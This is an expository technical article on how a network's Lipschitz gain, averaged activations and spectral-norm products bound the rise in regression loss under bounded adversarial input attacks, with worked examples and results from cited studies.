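# How stability across a neural network's layers limits the rise in regression loss under adversarial attack

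## Regression networks, bounded attacks and stability

A regression network is a neural network that predicts a number, such as the price of a house or tomorrow's temperature. A classification network picks a category instead. Both can be vulnerable to adversarial attacks, in which someone makes a small, carefully chosen change to an input that can sometimes push the output far from where it was.

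Stability is one defence against adversarial attacks. A network is stable in this sense if a small difference between two inputs cannot produce a large difference between its predictions. A bound on this amplification also limits how far a small attack can move the prediction, and therefore how much it can increase the error. A certificate is a proven bound of this kind that holds for every attack up to a stated size.

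### The network and its error

A layered network computes its prediction in steps. Write x₀ for the input, which is a list of numbers, and xₖ for the list that leaves layer k. Then

xₖ = σ(Wₖxₖ₋₁ + bₖ).

The matrix Wₖ holds the weights, the multipliers that set how strongly each number in one layer affects each number in the next. The biases bₖ are constants that shift the result, and training sets both the weights and the biases. The activation function σ then transforms the result nonlinearly, usually one entry at a time; without it, the whole network would reduce to a single linear formula. Combettes and Pesquet (2019), in *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators*, analyse networks of this form with a somewhat more general σ. In regression, the last layer often has no activation, so that the prediction can take any value.

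Three activation functions come up often. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Leaky ReLU instead multiplies negative numbers by a small constant. Tanh is an S-shaped curve that flattens out at −1 and 1. Their steepness is what matters for stability. None has a slope above 1 (for leaky ReLU, as long as the constant is at most 1), so applying one of these functions to two numbers never moves them farther apart.

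Some common activations have slopes greater than 1. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, gives a maximum slope of about 1.13 for GELU and 1.1 for Swish, two smooth relatives of ReLU. Combettes and Pesquet multiply Swish by 10/11 before including it in their framework, which brings its maximum slope down to 1. Published values can also be higher than necessary. Luo corrects the figure for the sigmoid, an S-shaped activation, from 1 to 1/4, so the old figure was a valid upper bound but four times too large.

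Let f be the whole network, x the unattacked input and y the correct answer, or target. The residual is the prediction minus the target, e = f(x) − y. The absolute loss is |e| and the squared loss is e². Both depend only on the size of the residual, and *Concave Certificates* (2026) treats regression losses in general as functions of |y − f(x)|. So if the target stays fixed, an attacker who can change only the input can raise the loss only by changing the prediction.

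### The attack and its budget

The attacker adds a change δ to the input, so that the network receives x + δ, and picks δ to make the loss as large as possible. The only restriction is ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖ is some measure of the size of δ and ε is the attack budget. The loss rise is the loss on the worst input within the budget minus the loss on the original input. (Letters vary between papers. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, write R for the budget and use ε for the output change they are willing to tolerate.)

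The US standards agency, NIST (2025), uses the term evasion attack for this kind of attack, which alters the input of a trained model, whereas a poisoning attack corrupts the training stage. It is also a white-box attack, because the attacker knows the whole network. NIST acknowledges that this is a very strong assumption, made to test systems against worst-case adversaries. The assumption is harmless for a certificate, because a limit that holds for every δ within the budget also holds for the δ that a less informed attacker would find.

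It is sometimes realistic to assume that an attacker has full knowledge of the model. Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) note in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* that the leading weather models are mostly open source. They attacked GenCast, a forecasting model from Google, and made it predict extreme weather that was not coming by altering about 0.1% of the measurements. They also shifted its forecast for Hurricane Katrina so that the storm appeared to miss New Orleans.

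Holding y fixed assumes that the attack does not meaningfully change the true answer. Nguyen and Raff (2018) made this assumption when they attacked small regression networks in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, but admitted that it is not strictly true. For example, a house with slightly more floor space is worth slightly more. An analysis must also specify whether the attacker knows the target. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, mostly assume that the attacker does not, and measure the attacked prediction against the noise-free answer for the original input. For the absolute loss, an attacker who sees the noisy target can cause an average error that exceeds this one by at most the average size of the noise.

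The budget limits the size of δ, so it needs a norm, which is a rule for measuring that size. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …), so the more an attacker with an ℓ2 budget changes one input, the less they can change the others. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single entry of δ, ignoring signs, so an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget may change every input by ε at the same time. With two inputs, the ℓ2 attacker can reach a disc of radius ε and the ℓ∞ attacker can reach the square around that disc. The corners of the square are about 1.4 times as far from the centre as the edge of the disc, and with m inputs this factor grows to √m.

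*Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (Ribeiro and Schön, 2022) shows how much the choice of attack norm can matter. In one of its examples, a linear model predicts y from m weakly informative inputs, and the best choice is to give every input the weight 1/√m. An ℓ2 attack with budget ε can move the prediction by at most ε, however many inputs there are, while an ℓ∞ attack with the same budget can move it by up to √m·ε. With 100 inputs and a budget of 0.1, these limits are 0.1 and 1. The model's squared error on clean data is 1/m, so adding inputs makes it more accurate but also easier to attack in ℓ∞.

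The units matter just as much. If an engineer switches the inputs from metres to kilometres and multiplies the weights by 1,000 to compensate, the predictions stay the same, but an attack budget of 0.1 grows from ten centimetres to a hundred metres. Ribeiro and Schön prove that, for linear models, dividing the inputs by a factor and multiplying the weights by it has the same effect on the attacked error as multiplying the budget by that factor. A claim that a model is "robust to attacks of size 0.1" therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the norm and the scaling. Nguyen and Raff normalised each input variable using statistics of the training data, then allowed an ℓ∞ change of 0.1 in those units. Imgrund and colleagues tied the budget for each weather variable to its natural variability, so that their changes would look like measurement noise.

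### Harm as a matter of degree

An attack on a classifier succeeds only if it pushes the input across a decision boundary, the line in input space where the predicted category changes. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (2018) points out that even the largest disturbance an attacker can cause in a classifier's output may leave the category unchanged. In regression, by contrast, any movement of the prediction away from the target increases the error, and a larger movement increases it more.

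Nguyen and Raff's experiments give a feel for the range. They trained networks with one hidden layer on several public data sets and attacked them in ten small steps, each in a direction that increases the loss, while keeping within the ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. These are their results for networks without any defence:

| Prediction task | Mean squared error, no attack | Mean squared error, under attack |
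|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices (thousands of dollars) | 14.7 | 48.9 |
| Number of murders in a community | 1,840 | 2,010 |
| Decay of a ship's gas-turbine compressor | 0.000338 | 0.0173 |

The typical error for the houses rises from roughly $3,800 to $7,000. Squared error rises by about 9% for the murder predictions, which were already poor, and about fiftyfold for the compressor predictions. All three attackers had the same nominal budget.

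An experiment like this measures only the error that one attack caused. A stronger attack might cause a larger error, so the measured error is a lower bound on the true worst case. A certificate gives an upper bound. The slack is the ratio of the certified bound to the true worst case, and a certificate with a slack of 1 is tight.

Attacks on a regression network can be classed as successes or failures by setting a threshold on the change in output. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020) counts an attack as successful only if it moves the output by at least a set amount. This is reasonable if the application determines that amount, such as the deviation at which a car leaves its lane. Otherwise, the success rate reflects the threshold as much as the network. Zhang and Frank also fix a tolerated output change, but then look for the largest attack budget at which they can guarantee that the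 change stays within that limit. *Robustly Reliable Learning for Regression* (2026) argues that certifying one exact value is practically impossible when outputs are continuous, and proposes guaranteeing a narrow range instead.

The goal is to limit how much a regression network's output changes under attack, not to eliminate the change. Nguyen and Raff note that a network with a constant output is immune to attack but useless, since a good regression network has to respond when its input changes.

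### Gain, and how a change travels through the layers

The gain of a network is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of different inputs u and v:

L = sup ‖f(u) − f(v)‖ / ‖u − v‖.

Here "sup" means the largest value, or the value that the ratios approach if none of them quite reaches it. Mathematicians call L the Lipschitz constant. (Many papers use that name for any number that is at least as large as all the ratios; the gain is the smallest such number.) The definition immediately gives

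‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖ ≤ Lε,

which is the inequality that Combettes and Pesquet propose as a certificate of robustness, provided that the estimate of L is tight. The gain inherits the fine print of the budget: it depends on the norm and on the units of the input. Unless a norm is stated, take it to be ℓ2.

Nguyen and Raff point out that a global limit, which applies to all inputs, reflects the steepest part of the function and gives little information about flatter regions, where the network may be much safer. The local gain is the same ratio with u and v confined to a neighbourhood of one input. Tanh, for example, has a gain of 1 because its slope reaches 1 at zero, but its local gain between 2.9 and 3.1 is only about 0.012.

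A map is nonexpansive if its gain is at most 1, so differences between inputs never grow. It is contractive if its gain is strictly below 1, so differences shrink by at least a fixed factor. ReLU and tanh are nonexpansive but not contractive, while halving a number is both. Both terms apply to single layers and to whole networks.

To see how an attack moves through the network, run it twice, once on x and once on x + δ, and let dₖ be the difference between the two runs after layer k. At the start d₀ = δ. In each layer, if the slope of σ never exceeds 1 in size:

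1. The weights turn the difference dₖ₋₁ into Wₖdₖ₋₁, and the bias cancels because it is the same in both runs.
2. The activation cannot enlarge any entry of that difference, so ‖dₖ‖ ≤ ‖Wₖdₖ₋₁‖.
3. Therefore ‖dₖ‖ ≤ ‖Wₖ‖·‖dₖ₋₁‖, where ‖Wₖ‖ is the spectral norm of Wₖ, the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector.

Repeating these steps from the first layer to the last gives a limit for the whole network, though often a loose one.

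### Stability of the learning algorithm

Learning theory also uses "stability" to describe learning algorithms, the procedures that turn a training set into a model. This notion, which Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) studied in *Stability and Generalization*, has little to do with attacks on inputs. It concerns how much the loss on a given test example changes when one training example is swapped for another and the model is retrained. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) defines uniform stability as the largest such change over all training sets, swaps and test examples.

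Stability is used to limit the generalization error, the gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters* (2026) restates a lemma of Bousquet and Elisseeff for algorithms that ignore the order of the training examples. Under this lemma, the expected gap equals the expected difference in loss on one example between a model that trained on it and a model that did not.

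Neither kind of stability implies the other. An algorithm that ignores its training data and returns f(x) = 1000x is perfectly stable in the learning-theory sense, but the function it returns has a gain of 1,000. An algorithm that returns the constant 0 or the constant 100, depending on its first training example, is badly unstable in that sense, but no attack on the input can change the prediction of the function it returns.

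### A network small enough to check by hand

A tiny network will serve to compare the different limits. It has two inputs, two hidden units with ReLU, and one output without an activation. The hidden weights are W₁ = diag(2, 0.5), meaning that the first hidden unit receives twice the first input and the second receives half the second input. The output weights are W₂ = (0.5, 2), and all biases are zero. Written out,

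f(x) = 0.5·max(0, 2x₁) + 2·max(0, 0.5x₂).

At the input (1, 1), the hidden values are 2 and 0.5, and the prediction is 2. If the target is 1.5, the residual is 0.5, the absolute loss is 0.5 and the squared loss is 0.25.

The attacker knows all of this and can change the input by at most 0.1 in ℓ2 norm. The prediction is already too high, so the attacker tries to raise it further. Changing only the first input, with δ = (0.1, 0), raises the first hidden value to 2.2 and the prediction to 2.1. The absolute loss becomes 0.6 and the squared loss 0.36, but other changes of the same size increase both losses more.

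## From a limit on the prediction to a limit on the loss

The best attack of length 0.1 on the small network at (1, 1) raises both inputs by the same amount, with δ = (0.0707, 0.0707). This raises the prediction from 2 to 2.141, so the residual grows from 0.5 to 0.641 and the squared loss from 0.25 to 0.411. No attack of this length does better, because the network's formula simplifies to max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂). An attack can therefore change the output by at most |δ₁| + |δ₂|, which is at most √2·ε when δ has length ε. The gain of this network is √2, or about 1.414.

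Finding the gain of a larger network is much harder, but the step from the gain to the loss is the same for every network, so we can take L as given for now. This assumption is plausible because *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants* (2026) describes a way of fitting regression networks that keeps the gain below a fixed limit while the error shrinks at almost the best possible rate.

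### The rise at one example

An attack changes the prediction by Δ = f(x + δ) − f(x), which turns the residual e into e + Δ. The gain guarantees that |Δ| ≤ Lε.

For the absolute loss, |e + Δ| ≤ |e| + |Δ|, so the loss rises by at most Lε, regardless of how accurate the original prediction was.

For the squared loss it does make a difference. Expanding the square gives

(e + Δ)² − e² = 2eΔ + Δ² ≤ 2|e|Lε + L²ε².

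The attacked loss is therefore at most (|e| + Lε)², which is how Ribeiro and Schön write the bound for nonlinear models.

The Huber loss treats small residuals like the squared loss and large ones like the absolute loss, which makes it less sensitive to outliers than the squared loss. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *H-Consistency Guarantees for Regression*, define it as ½e² when |e| ≤ κ and as κ|e| − ½κ² otherwise, where κ is the residual size at which the loss switches form. The magnitude of its slope grows with |e| until it reaches κ, then stays at κ. The rise is therefore at most |e|Lε + ½L²ε², half the limit for the squared loss, and also at most κLε.

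These are the largest possible rises for L = 1.414, ε = 0.1 and κ = 1:

| Residual | Absolute loss | Squared loss | Huber loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.141 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.141 | 0.161 | 0.081 |
| 2 | 0.141 | 0.586 | 0.141 |

Under the squared loss, an attack can raise the loss most on badly fitted examples. The loss at a residual of 2 can rise about 29 times as much as the loss at a perfect prediction, even though the attack moves both predictions equally far. A large rise in squared loss can therefore result from a poor fit rather than an unstable network. The percentage increase, however, is larger for smaller nonzero residuals. At a residual of 0.5 the loss can increase by 65%, while at a residual of 2 it goes from 4 to at most 4.586, an increase of 15%.

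If the prediction is perfect, only the term L²ε² remains, and halving the budget cuts the possible rise to a quarter. At a residual of 2, halving the budget only roughly halves the possible rise. A network that fits its training data perfectly has the advantage of zero residuals on that data, but rarely on new inputs.

### The average over a data set

Averaging the limit for the squared loss over many examples gives

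mean rise ≤ 2Lε·(mean absolute residual) + L²ε².

Researchers more often report the mean squared error (MSE) or its square root (RMSE) than the mean absolute residual. The mean absolute residual is never larger than the RMSE, so a looser limit on the mean rise is (RMSE + Lε)² − MSE. For the three residuals in the table, the mean absolute residual is 0.833 and the RMSE is 1.190, so the two limits are 0.256 and 0.357. The looser limit is about 40% higher here because one residual is much larger than the others. If all residuals had the same size, the limits would be equal. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) shows that, for linear models, the looser limit is the exact worst case against an attacker who can share one budget over the whole data set.

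An attack can therefore raise the RMSE by at most Lε. In Nguyen and Raff's tests, the RMSE for the ship's compressor rose from 0.018 to 0.132, so a typical shift of about 0.11 in the predictions is enough to explain the fiftyfold rise in squared error. The proportional rise was so large because the original error was so small. Since the attack budget was 0.1, the network's ℓ∞ gain must have been at least about 1.1 in the units of that experiment.

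### The Parseval inequality

Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, derived a more general limit. They assumed that the loss itself has a finite gain λ, meaning that moving the output by some distance changes the loss by at most λ times that distance. If Λ is the gain of the network (L in the notation used here), then

expected attacked loss ≤ expected loss + λΛε.

The attack changes the network's output by at most Λε, so it changes the loss by at most λΛε. This bound holds for every example, so it also holds for the average.

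Cisse and colleagues focused on classifiers. For the log-loss, the usual loss in classification, they bound λ by √2 with the ℓ2 norm on the outputs and by 2 with the ℓ∞ norm. In regression, λ is 1 for the absolute loss and κ for the Huber loss, which again gives the limits Lε and κLε.

The squared loss has no finite λ. Moving a residual from 0 to 1 raises the squared loss by 1, but moving it from 100 to 101 raises the loss by 201, and no constant is large enough for every residual. A finite λ exists only if something limits the residuals. *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks* (2025) gives the constant for predictions of size at most B_f and targets of size at most B_y. For two predictions a and b,

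(a − y)² − (b − y)² = (a − b)(a + b − 2y),

and the last factor is at most 2(B_f + B_y) in size, so this is a valid λ. One of the two predictions is the attacked one, so the limit B_f has to hold under attack as well. A network without an activation in its last layer has no such limit built in. Its designer has to clip the output or restrict the inputs.

This λ is based on the largest possible residual, so the resulting limit is loose for most examples. If predictions and targets all lie between −5 and 5, then λ = 20, and for L = 1.414 and ε = 0.1 the Parseval inequality limits the rise in loss to 2.83 for every example. For an example with a residual of 0.5, the direct formula gives a limit of 0.161, which is about 18 times smaller. The direct formula is therefore the better choice whenever the residuals are available, and the Parseval inequality is more useful when only the range of the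 outputs is known.

Saito and Roy (2018), in *Effects of Loss Functions And Target Representations on Adversarial Robustness*, applied the inequality to image classifiers trained on squared error. They passed the outputs through tanh and used targets between −1 and 1, so no entry of the residual could exceed 2 and λ was finite. They found smaller upper limits on the gain in these networks than in those trained on the log-loss, and took this as a sign of robustness. But the inequality depends on the product λΛ, and changing the loss also changes λ, so a smaller Λ alone does not establish greater robustness. The higher accuracy they measured under actual attacks is better evidence.

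Mao and colleagues built a training method on the same factorisation. If predictions and targets have size at most B, an attack raises the squared loss by at most 4B times the largest change in the prediction. (They print 3B, because they write the last factor as a + b + y.) Their method minimises an ordinary loss plus a multiple of that largest change. They compared it with training directly on the attacked squared loss, using a data set on wheat genetics and ℓ∞ attacks:

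| Training method | Error, no attack (ε = 0.01) | Error, attack with ε = 0.01 | Error, attack with ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked squared loss | 1.30 | 1.78 | 1.32 |
| Squared loss plus penalty | 1.22 | 1.62 | 1.32 |
| Huber loss plus penalty | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.34 |

With the larger budget, the attack raised the Huber model's error by 0.04, compared with 0.48 for direct training. Most of the improvement came with the switch to the Huber loss, since the penalty alone reduced the error under attack only to 1.62. With the smaller budget, the methods performed about equally well.

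### Why the squared-loss formula is exact for linear regression

The formulas so far give only upper limits, but for linear regression with one output, the limit for the squared loss is also the true worst case.

A linear model predicts f(x) = β₁x₁ + … + βₘxₘ, possibly plus a constant, which cancels when two predictions are subtracted. An attack that adds δ to the input changes the prediction by β·δ = β₁δ₁ + … + βₘδₘ. The largest value of β·δ over all δ of size at most 1 is the dual norm of β, written ‖β‖\*. An attack with budget ε can therefore move the prediction by at most ε‖β‖\*, and ‖β‖\* is the gain of the model. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, while the ℓ∞ norm and the ℓ1 norm, |β₁| + … + |βₘ|, are duals of each other.

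Ribeiro and Schön construct an attack that reaches this maximum:

1. Let s be 1 if the residual is zero or positive and −1 if it is negative, so that a move in the direction of s never takes the prediction towards the target.
2. For an ℓ2 budget, set δ = sεβ/‖β‖₂, which changes each input in proportion to its weight. For an ℓ∞ budget, change every input by the full ε, with the sign of sβᵢ. For an ℓ1 budget, spend everything on the input whose weight is largest in size.
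3. In each case β·δ = sε‖β‖\*, so the residual grows in size from |e| to |e| + ε‖β‖\*.

The attacked squared loss is then (|e| + ε‖β‖\*)², exactly the upper limit with L = ‖β‖\*. The slack is 1.

Take a model with weights (3, −4), a residual of 0.5 and a budget of 0.1. Before the attack, the squared loss is 0.25.

| Attack norm | Gain ‖β‖\* | Worst attack | Attacked squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
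| ℓ1 | 4 | (0, −0.1) | 0.81 |
| ℓ2 | 5 | (0.06, −0.08) | 1.00 |
| ℓ∞ | 7 | (0.1, −0.1) | 1.44 |

*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to every convex loss that never falls as the residual grows in size, including the absolute and Huber losses. For each of these losses, the worst-case loss is the loss at a residual of size |e| + ε‖β‖\*.

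The proof works because a linear model is equally steep everywhere, so the attacker can use the full gain at any input. It also matters that there is only one output. The prediction can only go up or down, and reversing δ reverses the move, so the attacker can always push it away from the target. (With several outputs, the residual may point in a direction in which the model amplifies little.)

The gradient of a network with one output lists the slopes of the output with respect to each entry of the input, and in a nonlinear network it varies from input to input. For a network with one output, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives the gain as the largest dual norm of the gradient over all inputs. A linear model has the gradient β at every input, but the small network has the gradient (1, 1) where both inputs are positive and (0, 0) where both are negative. Within the attack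 budget around (1, 1), the small network behaves like a linear model, so the rise of 0.161 is exact. At (−1, −1), no attack of size 0.1 changes the prediction, but the formula gives the same limit for the same residual. Ribeiro and Schön therefore claim only an upper bound for nonlinear models.

### What happens as the number of inputs grows

Ribeiro and Schön use the exact formula to study overparameterized linear regression, where the weights outnumber the training examples. Many sets of weights then fit the training data perfectly. They focus on the minimum-norm solution, the perfect fit with the smallest ‖β‖₂, and ask whether adding inputs makes it easier or harder to attack.

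Ribeiro and colleagues prove that adversarial training, which minimises the attacked loss on the training data, also produces the perfect fit with the smallest dual norm, for every budget up to a certain threshold. The squared-loss formula explains why. With zero residuals, the attacked training loss is exactly ε²‖β‖\*², so the perfect fit with the smallest dual norm has the lowest loss of all the perfect fits. Giving up the perfect fit would allow smaller weights, which would lower the loss by an amount proportional to ε², but the new residuals would raise it by an amount proportional to ε. If ε is small enough, the increase is larger than the decrease.

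For new inputs, averaging the exact formula gives

MSE + ε²‖β‖\*² ≤ attacked MSE ≤ (RMSE + ε‖β‖\*)².

The upper limit is at most twice the lower one, because (a + b)² ≤ 2(a² + b²). So the unattacked error and the dual norm together determine the attacked error to within a factor of two.

Consider ℓ2 attacks first. Suppose that the inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1, that the true weights have length r, and that the noise in the targets has variance σ². Let γ be the number of inputs m divided by the number of training examples n. For large data sets with γ above 1, random matrix theory gives

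‖β‖₂² ≈ r²/γ + σ²/(γ − 1).

Both terms shrink as γ grows, because the solution spreads its weight over more inputs. With r² = 2 and σ² = 1, the values Ribeiro and Schön used in one experiment, the squared norm falls from 2 at γ = 2 to 0.31 at γ = 10. The error without an attack hardly changes, going from 3.0 to 2.9, but with an attack budget of 2 the error falls from between 11 and 21 to between 4 and 8. Their simulations with 300 training examples followed these limits closely.

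The extra inputs don't help in the same way against ℓ∞ attacks. Here the gain is ‖β‖₁, which can be up to √m times as large as ‖β‖₂. In the simulations it stayed close to that maximum, so the factor √m cancelled the fall in ‖β‖₂ and the gain remained roughly constant. Ribeiro and Schön have not fully proved this, but they conjecture that, without noise, ‖β‖₁ averages about 0.8√n times the length of the true weights. They estimated the 0.8 from experiments. It is plausible, since a vector in a random direction would give a factor of √(2/π), or about 0.798.

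The result also depends on what it means to keep the budget fixed while m grows. An input vector with more entries is longer, and its largest entry tends to be larger too, so a budget of 0.1 becomes smaller in comparison. One can rescale the inputs to compensate, and the weights then grow by the same factor. For a fixed number of training examples and many more inputs, the gains change as follows:

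| Scaling of the inputs | Gain against ℓ2 attacks | Gain against ℓ∞ attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None, so each input keeps variance 1 | Falls as 1/√m | Roughly constant |
| Divide by √m, so the typical length stays constant | Roughly constant | Grows as √m |
| Divide by √(log m), so the typical largest entry stays constant | Falls as √(log m / m) | Grows as √(log m) |

With uncorrelated inputs, a model with fewer inputs than training examples can be more accurate than an overparameterized one, so there may be little reason to choose the overparameterized model. Ribeiro and Schön therefore also tested attacks on simulated data where more inputs do improve the predictions, because every input is a noisy measurement of the same 20 hidden factors. With 200 training examples and an attack budget of 0.1, the error under ℓ2 attacks kept falling as they added inputs. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the error grew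 in proportion to the number of inputs when they held the typical length of the input vector constant, but stayed almost flat when they instead fixed the typical size of its largest entry.

The growth in the first of these settings comes from a mismatch between the length of the attack and the length of the input. An ℓ∞ attack with budget ε can have a length of √m·ε, which grows with m, while the length of the input stays the same. If the input has length 1 and the budget is 0.1, the attack can be as long as the input at m = 100 and ten times as long at m = 10,000. Ribeiro and Schön point out that influential examples of fragile models contain this mismatch, often without making it explicit. The linear model with many weakly informative inputs, whose ℓ∞ gain was √m, contains it too. If an engineer normalises each input to variance 1 and fixes ε in those units, the first row of the table applies,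 and adding inputs leaves the ℓ∞ gain roughly unchanged.

Even with the mismatch, the right kind of training can prevent the growth. A penalty on the weights protects against an attack only if it limits the dual of the norm that the attacker uses. Ribeiro and Schön compared ridge regression, which penalises the squared ℓ2 norm of the weights, with the lasso, which penalises their ℓ1 norm. Under ridge regression, ‖β‖₁ kept growing with the number of inputs, however strong the penalty. Under the lasso it eventually fell towards zero, and adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks behaved much like the lasso. In tests with an attack budget of 0.01, the error under attack did not keep growing for models trained with either the lasso or adversarial training.

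## Combining the gains of the layers

Every limit given so far on the loss rise depends on the gain L of the whole network, which is hard to compute for most layered networks. Researchers therefore calculate upper limits on L from the weight matrices. An upper limit is enough for a certificate, because replacing L with a larger number loosens the limits on the loss rise but keeps them valid.

The methods in this section use the ℓ2 norm. With m inputs, the ℓ∞ gain is at most √m times the ℓ2 gain, because an attack with ℓ∞ norm ε can have an ℓ2 norm as large as √m·ε. For the small network, this gives a limit of √2·√2 = 2, which equals the true ℓ∞ gain. For an image with 784 pixels, the factor is 28, and the converted limit can be very loose.

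### The product of spectral norms

As we saw, layer k can lengthen the difference between two runs by at most the factor ‖Wₖ‖ if the slope of its activation never exceeds 1 in size. Over all K layers, this gives

L ≤ ‖W_K‖ · … · ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖.

Szegedy and colleagues used this product in 2013, in the paper that first drew attention to adversarial examples. *Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs* (2024) describes it as the earliest attempt to estimate the gain of a neural network. It is still popular because it needs only one number per layer. Programs usually find that number by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector settles into the direction that the matrix stretches most. (Power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below, so a strict certificate needs a small safety margin.)

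If every layer is nonexpansive, every factor is at most 1 and so is their product. The whole network is then nonexpansive at any depth. A nonexpansive network can still contain a layer that quadruples differences if another layer shrinks them to a quarter.

If each layer exceeds 1 by even a little, the excess compounds like interest:

| Spectral norm of each layer | 10 layers | 50 layers | 100 layers |
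|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.64 | 2.70 |
| 1.05 | 1.63 | 11.5 | 131 |
| 1.10 | 2.59 | 117 | 13,781 |

An engineer who bounds a network's gain by the product of its layers' spectral norms must keep each norm below 1.007 to guarantee a gain of at most 2 across 100 layers with equal norms. The actual gain can equal this product. For example, a chain of 100 single ReLU units, each with weight 1.05 and no bias, multiplies every positive input by 131.

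In most networks, though, the product of the layers' spectral norms overstates the gain. It is exact only if the difference that each layer stretches most leaves it in the direction that the next layer stretches most. In the small example, the first layer has a spectral norm of 2, which it reaches for changes in the first input. The second layer has a spectral norm of √4.25 ≈ 2.062, but it gives most of its weight to the second hidden unit. The product is 4.123, almost three times the true gain of 1.414.

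### Averaged activations

The product would be just as large if the activations could flip the sign of a difference, because it uses only the fact that they don't lengthen one. ReLU, tanh and most other common activations never flip a sign. Combettes and Pesquet use a property called averagedness to take advantage of this. An activation R is α-averaged, for some α between 0 and 1, if

R(x) = (1 − α)x + αQ(x),

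where Q is nonexpansive. In other words, R is a weighted average of the identity, which leaves its input unchanged, and some other function that never lengthens differences. ReLU is ½-averaged because

max(0, x) = ½x + ½|x|,

and the absolute value is nonexpansive.

For a network with two layers of weights, this splits the difference between two runs into a part that passes straight through the activation and a remainder. Let d be the difference between the inputs.

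1. The first weight matrix turns d into W₁d.
2. The activation turns W₁d into ½W₁d + ½r, where r is the difference between the two values of Q. The length of r is at most ‖W₁‖·‖d‖, but r can point in any direction.
3. The second matrix turns this into ½W₂W₁d + ½W₂r, whose length is at most ½‖W₂W₁‖·‖d‖ + ½‖W₂‖·‖W₁‖·‖d‖.

The gain is therefore at most

½(‖W₂W₁‖ + ‖W₂‖·‖W₁‖).

The averaged bound is the average of two quantities, the gain of the linear network left when the activation is removed and the product of the layers' spectral norms. In the small example, W₂W₁ = (1, 1) has norm 1.414 and the product of spectral norms is 4.123, so the averaged bound is (1.414 + 4.123)/2 = 2.769.

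With three layers of weights there are two activations, and each splits the difference in the same way. The four combinations give

¼(‖W₃W₂W₁‖ + ‖W₃W₂‖·‖W₁‖ + ‖W₃‖·‖W₂W₁‖ + ‖W₃‖·‖W₂‖·‖W₁‖).

If the difference passes through an activation unchanged, the matrices on either side stay inside one norm; otherwise, each side has a separate norm.

The number of terms doubles with each layer and reaches 524,288 for a network with 20 layers. Researchers often cite this as a reason not to use the method on deep networks. But Combettes and Pesquet also give a recursion that reuses the bounds for the earlier layers and needs only one norm for each run of consecutive layers, or 210 norms for 20 layers.

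For other values of α, the two-layer bound is (1 − α)‖W₂W₁‖ + α‖W₂‖·‖W₁‖, so a smaller α gives a tighter bound. Tanh has the same α as ReLU. Leaky ReLU with a constant of 0.1 has an α of 0.45, and rescaled Swish has an α of about 0.546. For the sine function, α is 1, so the bound is no tighter than the product ‖W₂‖·‖W₁‖.

*Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) uses the same idea under its control-theory name, loop transformation. It splits each activation into a linear part and a remainder, and also optimises how much goes into the linear part.

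### On/off patterns and the difficulty of an exact answer

Most activations act on each entry separately, and Combettes and Pesquet obtain a tighter limit for these. If the slope of such an activation lies between 0 and 1, the activation multiplies each entry of the difference by some factor between 0 and 1. In a three-layer network the final difference is then

W₃Λ₂W₂Λ₁W₁d,

where Λ₁ and Λ₂ are diagonal matrices that hold these factors. The worst case always occurs when every factor is either 0 or 1, as if each hidden unit were switched either off or on. The largest value of ‖W₃Λ₂W₂Λ₁W₁‖ over all on/off patterns is therefore an upper limit on the gain.

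Combettes and Pesquet prove that four quantities always come in the same order:

linear network ≤ on/off supremum ≤ averaged bound ≤ product of spectral norms.

They compared them on 1,000 random networks with 8 inputs and layers of 10, 6 and 3 units, drawing the weights from a normal distribution. These are the results as a share of the product:

| Quantity | Average | Smallest |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged bound | 0.67 | 0.51 |
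| On/off supremum | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Linear network | 0.37 | 0.12 |

The averaged bound reduces the product by about a third, while checking the patterns reduces it by more than half. The networks were tiny and untrained, so these percentages may not hold for real ones.

If no weight is negative, the on/off supremum equals the gain of the linear network, because switching a unit on can only add to the other contributions, so the worst pattern has every unit on. The small network has nonnegative weights, so its on/off supremum is ‖W₂W₁‖ = 1.414, the true gain. The result does not extend to activations that mix entries. Combettes and Pesquet give an example with positive weights where the linear network has a gain of 54.72, but one attack achieves a ratio of 58.18. For weights of either sign and activations that act entry by entry, they show that replacing every weight with its absolute value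 gives a linear network whose gain is an upper bound. This bound is quick to compute but ignores all cancellation.

Checking every pattern soon becomes impossible. The random networks had 16 hidden units whose patterns mattered, which gives 65,536 patterns, but 100 units would give about 10³⁰. Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, cite a 2018 proof by Virmaux and Scaman that computing the exact gain is NP-hard, so a fast method for all networks would also solve a large class of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Virmaux and Scaman's algorithm, SeqLip, only estimates the gain. Xu and Sivaranjani leave it out of their comparisons because its result is not a true upper bound and so can't serve as a certificate.

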